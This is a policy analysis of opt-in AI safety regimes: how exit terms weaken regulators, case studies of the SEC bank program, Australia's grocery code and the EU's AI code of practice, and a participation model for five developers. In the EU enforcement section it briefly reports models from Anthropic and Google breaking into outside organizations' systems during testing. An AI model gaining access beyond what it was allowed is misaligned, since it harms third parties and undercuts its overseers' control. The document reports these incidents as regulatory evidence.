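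An opt-in regime could influence later laws in the same way. If it required only what developers found convenient, legislators might copy that weak standard into a mandate. But if it included outside testing and limits set by someone other than the developer, its members would show that companies can operate under such duties. They would then have a reason to support extending them to rivals that had stayed out.

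## Setting the terms of exit

A developer may be able to weaken duties it finds too expensive just by being free to leave. Suppose, to use invented figures, that membership is worth $50 million a year to a developer and its duties cost $30 million. The regulator proposes a new safety test costing $25 million. The developer would then lose $5 million a year by staying, so it can credibly threaten to quit, which would free it from the old duties as well as the new test. The regulator settles for a weaker test costing $15 million. The developer stays, so the membership list doesn't show that the threat weakened the test.

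If leaving had itself cost the developer $10 million a year, the regulator could have insisted on the full test. Exit terms therefore affect what a regulator can demand of members that never leave. They matter most when a scheme has few members, because a regulator with thousands of members can tolerate losing one.

### Supervising Wall Street by consent

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the brokerage businesses of the big investment banks but had no authority over their parent companies. It tried to fill this gap with a voluntary program for "consolidated supervised entities", which it set up in *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers That Are Part of Consolidated Supervised Entities* (2004).

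The banks had two reasons to join. One was that the European Union had decided to supervise financial groups as a whole unless their home country already did. An American bank without such a supervisor might have had to set up a separate European holding company, which the SEC thought would cost about $8 million a year.

The other was a lighter capital rule. A brokerage must keep enough liquid assets to pay its customers and creditors if it gets into trouble. When it measures those assets, it deducts an amount for the risk that its holdings will lose value. The standard rule set that amount, but a member could calculate it with its own mathematical models. The SEC expected this to cut the deductions by about 40 percent on average.

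The SEC estimated that the lighter rule would be worth about $26 million a year to the 11 firms it expected to join, or $2.4 million each. That is less than a third of the saving in Europe. But the estimate assumed that the firms would earn only 0.2 percentage points more on the capital they freed. Coffee (2009), in *Enhancing Investor Protection and the Regulation of Securities Markets*, told the Senate that the banks lobbied hard for the change and knew it would let them borrow more, so it was probably worth much more to them than the SEC thought.

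In return, the parent companies agreed to report their capital every month, let the SEC examine their books, and run risk controls across the whole group. They also had to hold enough liquid assets to survive a year without unsecured borrowing.

A bank could leave with 45 days' notice, although the SEC could lengthen the period if the public interest required it. The SEC could also expel a bank by revoking its exemption from the standard capital rule. But the parent company had accepted supervision only as a condition of that exemption, so expelling a bank would also have ended the SEC's supervision of its parent.

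### Bear Stearns followed the rules and collapsed

Seven firms joined. The SEC directly supervised the parent companies of Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The Federal Reserve already supervised the other two, Citigroup and JP Morgan.

In March 2008, rumors that Bear Stearns was short of cash made lenders refuse to deal with it, even when it offered good collateral. Within days, JP Morgan agreed to buy it with financing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Six months later, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), by the SEC Office of Inspector General, reported that the bank had collapsed despite meeting the program's capital and liquidity requirements.

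SEC staff knew that Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its own internal limits allowed, that it had borrowed heavily, and that its risk managers sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages. But they didn't make the bank reduce its mortgage holdings or its debt. The SEC had also admitted four of the five banks, including Bear Stearns, before it finished inspecting them.

Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, blamed the program's design. In a memo attached to the report, he wrote that "voluntary regulation does not work" and that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the program in several ways. He repeated the point that September in the SEC statement ending the program. By then Lehman had failed and Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale. Hamilton explains in *SEC's Consolidated Supervised Entities Program Ended* that the remaining banks came under mandatory supervision by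 the Federal Reserve.

None of the seven had withdrawn. If Cox is right, the exit right caused harm even though no one used it, much as in the invented example. But Cox gave no instance of a bank threatening to leave, or of the SEC dropping a demand because a bank might leave. Cox also had reason to prefer an explanation that blamed Congress for not giving the SEC more power.

### Was the exit right to blame?

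Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, puts more weight on weak supervision. The SEC assigned three people to monitor each bank, and those three had to judge risk models that the bank could hire scores of economists and analysts to build. The Federal Reserve, by comparison, permanently stations staff inside the banks it supervises. The SEC Office of Inspector General counted about 13 monitors and seven inspectors in total. In 2007 Cox moved responsibility for inspecting the parent companies to another division, which had not completed any inspections when the auditors checked.

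Coffee also points out that all five banks increased their debt relative to their equity after joining, and that Bear Stearns' total assets reached 33 times its equity. In *Testimony of William H. Donaldson Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Donaldson (2010), who chaired the SEC when it created the program, disputes the implication that the program removed a limit on borrowing. He says that the older rules had never limited the parent companies' debt, and that large brokerages hadn't faced a simple debt ratio since the 1970s. On his account, the program gave the SEC more oversight than before, though still not enough.

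The best evidence against Cox's explanation is that mandatory supervision didn't work well either. Donaldson notes that the rules for ordinary banks and insurers were also insufficient. According to ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector*, the official inquiry into the crisis found in 2011 that the SEC could have required more capital from the investment banks but didn't. The inquiry also found that the New York Fed could have restrained Citigroup, which had no right to opt out of supervision.

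Leaving would also have hurt a bank, which would have gone back to the standard capital rule and might have faced European supervisors. The SEC could therefore have had some confidence that Bear Stearns would stay even if told to hold fewer mortgages.

The exit right may still have contributed. A regulator that supervises by consent may ask for less even if no firm threatens to leave, and the SEC might have hired more monitors if Congress had ordered it to run the program. But the inspector general expressly did not try to establish what caused the collapse, and the case shows much more clearly that the SEC failed to use the power it had. Strict exit terms would do little for an AI scheme that had only three people monitoring each developer.

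### Supermarkets that could walk away

Australia's Food and Grocery Code was a closer match to the design that AI policy writers have in mind, because it had legal force under Parliament's competition law and a public agency could take members to court. The code dates from 2015 and sets rules for how supermarkets treat the farmers and manufacturers who supply them, including limits on changing contracts retroactively and charging suppliers for promotions. The supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths wrote the original version with a suppliers' association.

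Australia's Food and Grocery Code of Conduct bound only companies that signed it. A company joined by writing to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) and could leave the same way at any time. Four companies belonged: Woolworths, Coles, Aldi and Metcash, a wholesaler that supplies independent stores. Although membership was voluntary, these four held 82 percent of the market, according to the Australian Treasury's consultation paper *Independent Review of the Food and Grocery Code of Conduct 2023-24* (2024).

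The code was binding, but it had no penalties, so the ACCC couldn't seek a fine for a breach. It could issue a public warning, seek a court order to stop the breach, or ask a court to make a chain compensate a supplier. Rod Sims, a former head of the ACCC, compared the code to a speed limit with no punishment for exceeding it.

Suppliers rarely used the code's system for resolving disputes. From 2021, a supplier could complain to an arbiter whom the supermarket appointed and paid. By February 2024, there had been five complaints. Supporters of the code took the low number as a sign of good relations. Critics thought suppliers feared that a supermarket would stop stocking their products if they complained.

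Some evidence favoured the supporters. In a survey for 2022–23, 80 percent of the suppliers who answered said their supermarket always or mostly treated them fairly and respectfully. The share reporting no problems of the kind the code covers ranged from 65 percent for Woolworths to 83 percent for Aldi. But few suppliers took part, and those most afraid of retaliation may have been the least willing to answer. Craig Emerson, the economist who reviewed the code for the government, also heard many accounts of supermarkets demanding payments to protect their profit margins.

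Emerson's final report, the Australian Treasury's *Independent Review of the Food and Grocery Code of Conduct* (2024), accepted that conduct might have improved somewhat but recommended making the code mandatory. It argued that an effective code must "not be undermined by the threat of signatories walking away". The ACCC had told the review that companies shouldn't be able to opt in or out of such rules to suit their commercial interests, while Metcash thought nobody had made the case for a mandatory code.

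All four companies were still members when Emerson reported, and the review doesn't describe any of them using the threat of leaving to get its way. The lack of penalties and suppliers' fear of retaliation are better documented problems. A mandate alone doesn't remove that fear, so Emerson also recommended an anonymous complaints channel and stronger rules against retaliation.

The right to exit would have made the lack of penalties hard to fix. If Parliament had added large fines but left membership optional, the chains would have had a good reason to resign before the fines took effect, and could have done so with a letter.

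The Australian government accepted all 11 of Emerson's recommendations in its *Government response to the Independent Review of the Food and Grocery Code* (Treasury, 2024). A mandatory code replaced the voluntary one on April 1, 2025, when the old code was due to lapse. It covers supermarket businesses with more than A$5 billion in annual revenue, which at the time of the review meant the same four companies. Under the recommendations, the maximum fine for the most harmful breaches is the greatest of A$10 million, three times the benefit gained or, if that benefit cannot be calculated, 10 percent of the previous year's turnover.

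One advantage of the voluntary version was that the chains, by signing it, had agreed to pay compensation of up to A$5 million if their arbiter proposed it and the supplier accepted. The Australian constitution doesn't let a mandatory code impose binding arbitration on a company, so Emerson had to get the four chains to agree to it separately. American law differs, but an opt-in agreement might likewise be useful alongside an AI mandate, to cover things the government can't compel.

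### Farms leave for ordinary reasons

Farms regularly give up organic certification, often because the higher price for organic food no longer justifies the fees and paperwork, or because the farmer loses a buyer or retires. Some farmers keep farming in much the same way and sell to customers who already trust them.

The total number of certified farms doesn't show this turnover. If 1,000 farms left in a year and 1,200 joined, the total would rise by 200 and the program would seem to be simply growing. Even a count of departures wouldn't show how much harm they did, because it would include both farmers who retired and farmers who went back to synthetic pesticides.

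No single farm can bargain with the Agriculture Department by threatening to leave, since the department would hardly notice. A supermarket with 37 percent of the market, as Woolworths had, has much more leverage, and so does one of five frontier developers. A low exit rate is therefore poor evidence that a small scheme is working, since members may be content because the regulator never asks for much.

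### How developers have changed their own promises

No frontier developer has yet had the chance to quit a scheme like this one, but several have revised their own safety frameworks, and some of those frameworks explicitly allow for weaker commitments. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised that April, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

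Anthropic has mostly changed the rules themselves. In May 2025, shortly before it released the first model under its stricter security standard, it narrowed the range of insiders that the standard had to protect against. In early 2026 it dropped its guarantee about new releases. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) calls the policy "a voluntary framework" and lists three further versions that took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. Frequent revisions don't necessarily loosen the rules, and some rules do need updating that often.

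Developers also tighten their practices voluntarily. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished building an automated system for attacking its own safeguards almost three months ahead of its target. On November 30, 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, paired its voluntary actions with proposals for legislation. A pause is much more expensive than the steps most pledges require, but Anthropic chose it and can end it.

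These changes suggest that a developer under pressure would probably ask for an exception or a milder reading of the rule, pointing to a rival that had no such duty, rather than resign immediately. The evidence is imperfect because a company can rewrite a voluntary framework and face little more than criticism, whereas it would lose the benefits of membership if it left a binding scheme.

A scheme could plan for such requests by letting a member apply to suspend a particular duty when an outsider releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI's conditions would be a reasonable starting point, but the regulator, not the developer, would decide whether they had been met, and the suspension would expire unless the regulator renewed it.

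### What leaving should cost

Earlier schemes differ widely in what they ask of a member that leaves.

| Scheme | Notice | After leaving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organic certification | None, but the departure date can't be in the past | No organic claims |
| EU Ecolabel | Three months | No use of the label |
| SEC bank program | 45 days, which the SEC could change | Return to the standard capital rule |
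| Australian grocery code, before 2025 | None; a letter at any time | Only general competition and consumer law |
| EU-US Data Privacy Framework | Advance notice to the Commerce Department | Protect, return or delete the data received as a member |

A developer might join an AI scheme to get new chips and protection from lawsuits, then use the chips to train a powerful model. The scheme requires an outside assessment before release. Just as the assessment begins, the developer learns that a rival is about to release something similar and decides to leave the scheme.

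A notice period would delay a developer's exit, but perhaps not by enough. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 took 11 weeks. If a developer gave 45 days' notice on the first day of an 11-week assessment, it could release the model more than four weeks before the assessment was finished. A much longer fixed period would cover more cases, but it would also delay the exit of a developer that had nothing dangerous in progress. It would be better for the notice period to end only when the developer has completed the required assessments of every model it trained as a member.

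Trailing duties would require the developer to keep protecting a model's weights from theft, watching for misuse and reporting incidents after release, for as long as it kept or offered the model. The duties would have to cover new models built from the old one, or the developer could make a small change and declare the result a different product. The scheme would also need an enforcer with authority over former members and money to check on them. It could collect that money as a deposit when a developer joins.

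Some of these duties become impossible to fulfil if the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't monitor them or take the model back. A scheme would have to address the release of weights before it happens, because no exit term could restore the developer's control afterwards.

Repayment is fair in principle but hard to carry out. The developer could sell back the chips, but it would keep what it had learned by using them. Protection from lawsuits is even harder to return, because nobody knows which suits victims would have filed. The scheme could end the protection for harms that occur after the developer leaves, which requires no calculation. For past harms, it could charge a fixed sum, say half the estimated value of the last year's protection. If that protection was worth $60 million, leaving would cost $30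 million, which the developer would weigh against the profit from an earlier release. A leading model might earn far more than that in a few weeks, so repayment alone probably wouldn't stop a developer in a race from leaving.

Larger repayments would deter departure better but, like a lock-in, would also deter joining.

A bar on re-entry would be a poor choice for this industry. Organic certifiers can shut out a farm for five years after revoking its certificate because shoppers can buy from someone else. If a scheme shut out one of five frontier developers for five years, the public would lose the protection of that developer's safety duties throughout. The scheme could instead let the developer return whenever it liked, with all the duties applying at once and the benefits resuming only after a year or two. The developer might not accept those terms, but it couldn't leave for one risky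 release and regain the benefits by returning the next month.

A duty to give public reasons is the least burdensome of the five terms. The Commerce Department already publishes why each former member left the Data Privacy Framework's list, and California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification for any material change to its safety framework. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its policy showing each change. A departing developer could satisfy a vague rule by citing "changed business needs", so the scheme should require it to name the duties it objects to, any model still under assessment, and any test that a model has failed. If the statement were false and customers relied on it, the developer could face a deception claim.

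The most useful combination would attach the duties to the model. A developer could leave the scheme at any time, and its future models would be free of the scheme's rules, but any model it had trained with the scheme's benefits would remain subject to the assessment and the trailing duties. This would remove most of the incentive to quit just before a difficult test. Developers would also accept it more easily than a five-year lock-in like the one in the earlier example, because they would know the extent of their commitment before they started training.

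It would not cover the next model, which the developer could train outside the scheme from the start. That is tolerable only if developers that leave fall back under a reasonably strict law. The opt-in clauses in the three state AI laws have such a fallback. The SEC program had one for the banks' brokerage businesses, but American law provided none for their parent companies.

A developer should also be able to leave free of charge if it loses what it bargained for. This could happen if a court struck down the protection from lawsuits, the government stopped supplying the chips, or the regulator raised a duty beyond a limit it had promised to respect. Charging for exit in these cases would make other developers wary of joining. A developer that leaves this way should still have to guard the models it already has, because the government's breaking the deal doesn't make a dangerous model any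 safer.

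## How developers responded to the EU code of practice

Letting companies leave a voluntary regime freely does the least harm when a reasonably strict law still covers those that leave. The European Union already has such an arrangement. Companies can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or withdraw their signature, at any time, but the EU's AI Act imposes the underlying duties whether they sign or not. Most of the leading American developers had signed the code by August 2025.

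### One compulsory law, several ways to comply

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires the company to document the model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. For the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires the company to test the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft.

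The Act presumes that a model has capabilities of this order if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to the European Commission's questions and answers about the code. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the three American state laws.

A duty to "reduce risks" is vague, so the Act provides for codes of practice to fill in the details. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose AI after consulting more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia and elsewhere. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and contain 40 measures according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission found the code adequate on August 1, 2025.

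Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign have to show compliance another way. According to its *General FAQ* on signing, the European Commission expects non-signatories to explain their approach, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, so the code becomes a standard of comparison even for them.

| | Company that signs | Company that doesn't |
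| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties under the Act | All of them | All of them |
| Way to show compliance | Follow the code | Other adequate means, which it must explain |
| Expected scrutiny | Mainly checks on whether it follows the code | Possibly more requests for information and for access to test its models |
| Maximum fine for breaking the Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
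| Exit | At any time | Nothing to leave |

### What a signature adds in law

A signature adds very little. The Commission states that the code "does not impose obligations" beyond those in the Act. The person who signs must have authority to bind the company, but the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature only as a signal that the company intends to follow the code. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.)

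The Commission can't fine a company just for breaking the code. It would have to show that the company broke the Act itself or defied one of the Commission's formal demands. Still, a signatory that skipped a promised test would lose its easiest proof of compliance, and the AI Office would know what to ask about.

In return, signatories get less paperwork, more legal certainty and more trust from the regulator. For a year, until August 2, 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

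It is less clear whether signing the code reduces fines. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect smaller fines. Article 101, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, but doesn't specify whether they should lower the fine. A regulator could reasonably be harsher with a company that promised to run a test and then didn't.

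The Act presumes that a company complies with the law only if it meets a "harmonised standard", a formal European technical standard. Following the code does not create that presumption, and companies can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard exists.

The code's exit terms are the loosest of any scheme considered so far, except perhaps the old Australian grocery code's. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and the Commission's FAQ mentions no notice period, fee or continuing obligations after withdrawal. This matters less than it would in other schemes because a developer that quit the day before a difficult test would still have to assess and reduce the model's risks under Article 55, and persuade the AI Office that its alternative method was as good as the code's.

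The code also does not bind companies to future terms they haven't seen, and neither does the EU Ecolabel. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, but when the text changes, signatories receive an invitation to sign the new version.

### What the safety chapter requires

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It contains ten commitments, which follow a model from development through release.

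A signatory first writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each model, the signatory must then examine at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, and may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks to be within those limits.

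Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A signatory can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The signatory must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, though it can sometimes get another 15 business days. It must update the report at least every six months while the model is among the signatory's most capable on the market.

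Deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm, and run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- *Serious disruption of critical infrastructure:* two days.
- *Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights:* five days.
- *Death:* ten days.
- *Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment:* 15 days.

The code's deadline for reporting theft fills a gap in the American state laws, which don't require a report if nobody was hurt. The code also goes further than California and New York by requiring outside evaluation. But it shares the central weakness of all three state laws, which is that the developer chooses how much risk is acceptable.

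Some commitments are also hard to interpret. Commitment 8 concerns who inside a company is responsible for risk, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still interpreting it in October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared. A company must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. It must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. An inspector could check most of this from an organization chart and a budget. Companies must also promote "a healthy risk culture", which would be much harder to check.

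Critics disagreed over whether the drafters had been too strict or too lenient. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes a letter from members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who objected to late changes that removed public transparency measures and weakened risk assessment. They also complained that most AI companies had reportedly seen the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, thought the same text went beyond the AI Act and would burden signatories. The MEPs' complaint is more worrying for anyone designing an opt-in scheme, because the companies a regulator most wants to recruit also have the most influence over the entry standard.

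### Who signed and who refused

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 26 signatories in early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European developers Aleph Alpha and Mistral.

Several developers signed the code but had complaints. According to the news site TechInformed, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, worried that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, particularly through departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and demands that expose trade secrets. Microsoft's Nanna-Louize Linde said the company was signing to build trust in its models, but that the Act needed simplifying.

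Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the rest "overreach", objecting mainly to the copyright provisions. The Commission had confirmed in July that companies could sign some chapters and not others (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI model providers told they can opt out*). A company that skips a chapter loses the benefits of signing only for that chapter, so xAI has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. An American scheme could also let companies sign by chapter. A regulator could then recruit a company for safety duties even if they disagree about everything else, without rewarding the company for duties it refused.

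Meta did not sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did, so its objection can't have been only to the copyright rules. Lawyers at William Fry saw legal uncertainty for companies that didn't sign, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. Kaplan and the lawyers could both be right, because signatories don't know how the AI Office will read a phrase like "healthy risk culture", while companies that stay out don't know what it will accept in place of the code.

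No major Chinese developer has signed either. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that haven't. They haven't given public reasons as detailed as Meta's. If they offer their models in the EU, the Act applies to them too, but collecting a fine from a company with little business in Europe could be difficult.

The American government objected that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign the code. This is an exaggeration, as Meta's refusal shows, but companies do face pressure to sign. That pressure comes mostly from the Act, since companies that stay out of the code must follow the same law under a less predictable regulator.

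### Why the list got shorter

By September 2026 the European Commission listed only 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed one chapter. Earlier versions of the list don't support the conclusion that companies began to leave once fines became possible.

The European Commission's list of signatories had grown to 28 by April 2026. The German image-model developer Black Forest Labs and two others had joined, and one small firm, Re-AuditIA, was no longer listed. By August 1, the day before enforcement began, the Commission had added AI Studio Delta and removed eight others: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing.

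The Commission gave no reason for these changes. Some of the eight may have withdrawn because of the approaching deadline. Others may have closed, changed their names or turned out not to need the code. The Commission lets "potential future" providers of general-purpose models sign, so a firm could have joined without having a model and later dropped its plans. The Commission may also have tidied the list before it started enforcing the rules.

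None of the eight signatories that left is a frontier developer, and every large American company that signed in 2025 was still listed in September 2026. The departures are therefore almost no evidence of whether a frontier developer would quit under pressure.

The number of firms in a scheme can be a poor guide to its effect on safety. A scheme could lose eight small firms without much effect, while losing OpenAI alone would matter a great deal.

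### The first months of enforcement

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, order companies to reduce risks, fine companies, and have models taken off the market. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that these powers began on schedule, while the Act's rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, were delayed to December 2027. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

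The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. By August the office expected companies to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Companies with the most capable models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

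Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission's questions to AI developers covered protection against theft, outside evaluators' access to models, and how companies monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive another, and then a fine.

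Companies' conduct before they release a model is the harder test. OpenAI had its Hugging Face incident in July, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations that summer. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report, says that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

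Both companies had signed the code, but signing didn't protect them from a formal inquiry, nor should it have. The inquiry is also a small argument for binding duties over pledges, because with only a pledge, the regulator would have had to accept whatever documents the companies chose to send.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, when a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The question of coverage will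 therefore probably come up again however the first cases end.

Signatories of the code promise to assess a model's risks throughout its life and to continue developing it only if those risks are acceptable. If the lawyers are right, that promise covers dangerous testing, which the Act does not. But the promise adds no legal duty, so the Commission couldn't fine a signatory for breaking it, whereas it could under an opt-in binding regime.

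The Commission may also lack the staff to pursue many such cases. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the unit watched only five frontier developers, it would have about seven people for each, more than twice what the SEC had for each investment bank, but it has to deal with other companies too. By October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) was reporting criticism within Europe of the pace and resources of enforcement.

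The Commission hadn't announced any fines under these powers by early December 2026. That isn't surprising after four months, since it must first gather evidence and give a company its preliminary findings.

### Do non-signatories get rougher treatment?

The Commission warned that non-signatories might face more requests for information and more testing. The public can't yet tell whether they do, because the Commission hasn't named the companies it has contacted. Journalists have identified only two, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both signed the code, and the Commission probably contacted them because of what their models did.

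Virkkunen said the Commission didn't send the safety requests to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them. Not receiving a request could be the benefit signatories were promised, since they belong to a task force that the AI Office chairs. But Virkkunen didn't say that the companies that received no request had signed.

The Commission sent copyright requests to more than 30 companies. Only 21 companies had signed the code's copyright chapter, so at least ten recipients had not. Virkkunen said the requests went to developers that hadn't published the required form on training data or hadn't answered informal questions. This suggests the Commission chose companies by their conduct rather than by whether they had signed, though signatories may have been more likely to answer the informal questions.

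This uncertainty weakens the incentive to sign. A company deciding whether to sign the next version of the code would like to know how many requests Meta has received compared with Google, and how long each company took to answer. The Commission could publish these figures without revealing trade secrets.

### Did signing change what companies do?

There is little evidence that the code changed developers' safety practices. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work lined up with the code. The description is useful for knowing what the company says it does. But OpenAI published its first safety framework in 2023, well before the code existed, so aligning with it may have required more writing than new safety work.

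The incidents of 2026 count somewhat against the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all promised to keep their models' risks acceptable during development, and models from all three broke into outside systems during tests. We don't know how many incidents there would have been without the code, and companies may have disclosed some of the 2026 incidents partly because of it. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, but Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

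Compliance with the Act itself was also patchy during the first year. Many developers published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none, although the law had required one for new models since August 2025. Companies were slow to perform this legal duty before anyone could fine them, so a voluntary signature alone probably didn't achieve much more.

Isolating the code's effect would be difficult even with better data. California's SB 53 began requiring similar frameworks in January 2026, and the AI Act applied to signatories and non-signatories alike. xAI might offer the best comparison because it signed the safety chapter but not the copyright chapter. If its safety practices improved after 2025 while its copyright practices didn't, that would be weak evidence of an effect, although the company presumably signed the safety chapter because it found those duties easier.

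### What the high take-up does and doesn't prove

Nearly all the leading American developers signed the code, even though it offered modest benefits and no protection from lawsuits. That is impressive, but a similar offer might not work without the AI Act behind it.

Signing the code added almost no duties, because a developer that refused still had to meet the Act's requirements. Even a slightly easier relationship with the regulator could therefore make signing worthwhile. Suppose the Act costs a developer $40 million a year, and following the code lowers that to $38 million by saving on lawyers (both figures are invented). The developer will sign to save $2 million a year, but without the Act, signing the same code would add $38 million to its annual costs.

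So the EU has tested whether companies will choose a convenient way to comply with a mandate, not whether they will volunteer for duties they could otherwise avoid. The companies' signatures are better evidence for the "federal standard" clauses in the American state laws, which also let developers choose how to meet a duty they already have.

Another part of the AI Act, Article 93, comes closer to the opt-in design. Before ordering a company to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can hold talks with it. The company may then offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding and close the matter. OpenAI could, for instance, offer to run every cyberattack test on computers with no internet connection. It would be free not to make the offer, but once the Commission had accepted it by formal decision, OpenAI could not drop the commitment, although it could still drop the code. The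 company's incentive to make the offer would be to end the investigation.

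## Whether the design holds in a small, competitive industry

Without a law like the EU's AI Act behind it, an opt-in regime keeps its members only while membership suits them, which depends heavily on what their rivals do. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, writes that the letter drew tens of thousands of signatures but no company paused, because none could be confident the others would follow.

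### A race among five developers

Suppose the frontier consists of five developers (all the figures in this example are invented). Membership is worth 30 a year to each of them. The duties cost a member 10, and it loses another 8 for every rival that stays outside, because an outsider can release its models sooner. With *N* developers and *k* members, each member's yearly gain is:

*30 − 10 − 8(N − k)*

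An outsider gains and loses nothing, for now. The table also shows what happens if there are two more developers that will never join.

| Members | Cost to each, five developers | Net gain | Cost to each, seven developers | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42 | −12 | 58 | −28 |
| 2 | 34 | −4 | 50 | −20 |
| 3 | 26 | 4 | 42 | −12 |
| 4 | 18 | 12 | 34 | −4 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 26 | 4 |

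With five developers, none would join alone, because the sole member would pay 42 for something worth 30. But if all five were members, each would pay only 10 and none would want to leave. The same companies facing the same duties can therefore all join or all stay out, depending on what each expects the others to do.

A minimum-participation clause can take the five developers from none signing to all signing. Suppose the duties and benefits begin only when three developers have signed. If fewer than two others sign, a developer's signature has no effect. If two or more others sign, signing leaves it at least 4 better off. Signing can't leave a developer worse off, so all five have reason to sign.

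If the clause required only two members, those two could lose 4 each, so a cautious developer might not sign. Requiring all five would protect everyone, but any one developer could then block the scheme until it got softer terms. If the clause required three, it would take three developers refusing together to block the scheme.

### Two developers that never join

The two permanent outsiders might be foreign companies that the government can't reach, or an American company that objects on principle, as Meta did to the EU code. The other five can still all stay in the scheme, since each loses 26 and gains 30 by taking part. But if one of them leaves, the loss to each of the other four rises to 34, so they leave too and the scheme has no members.

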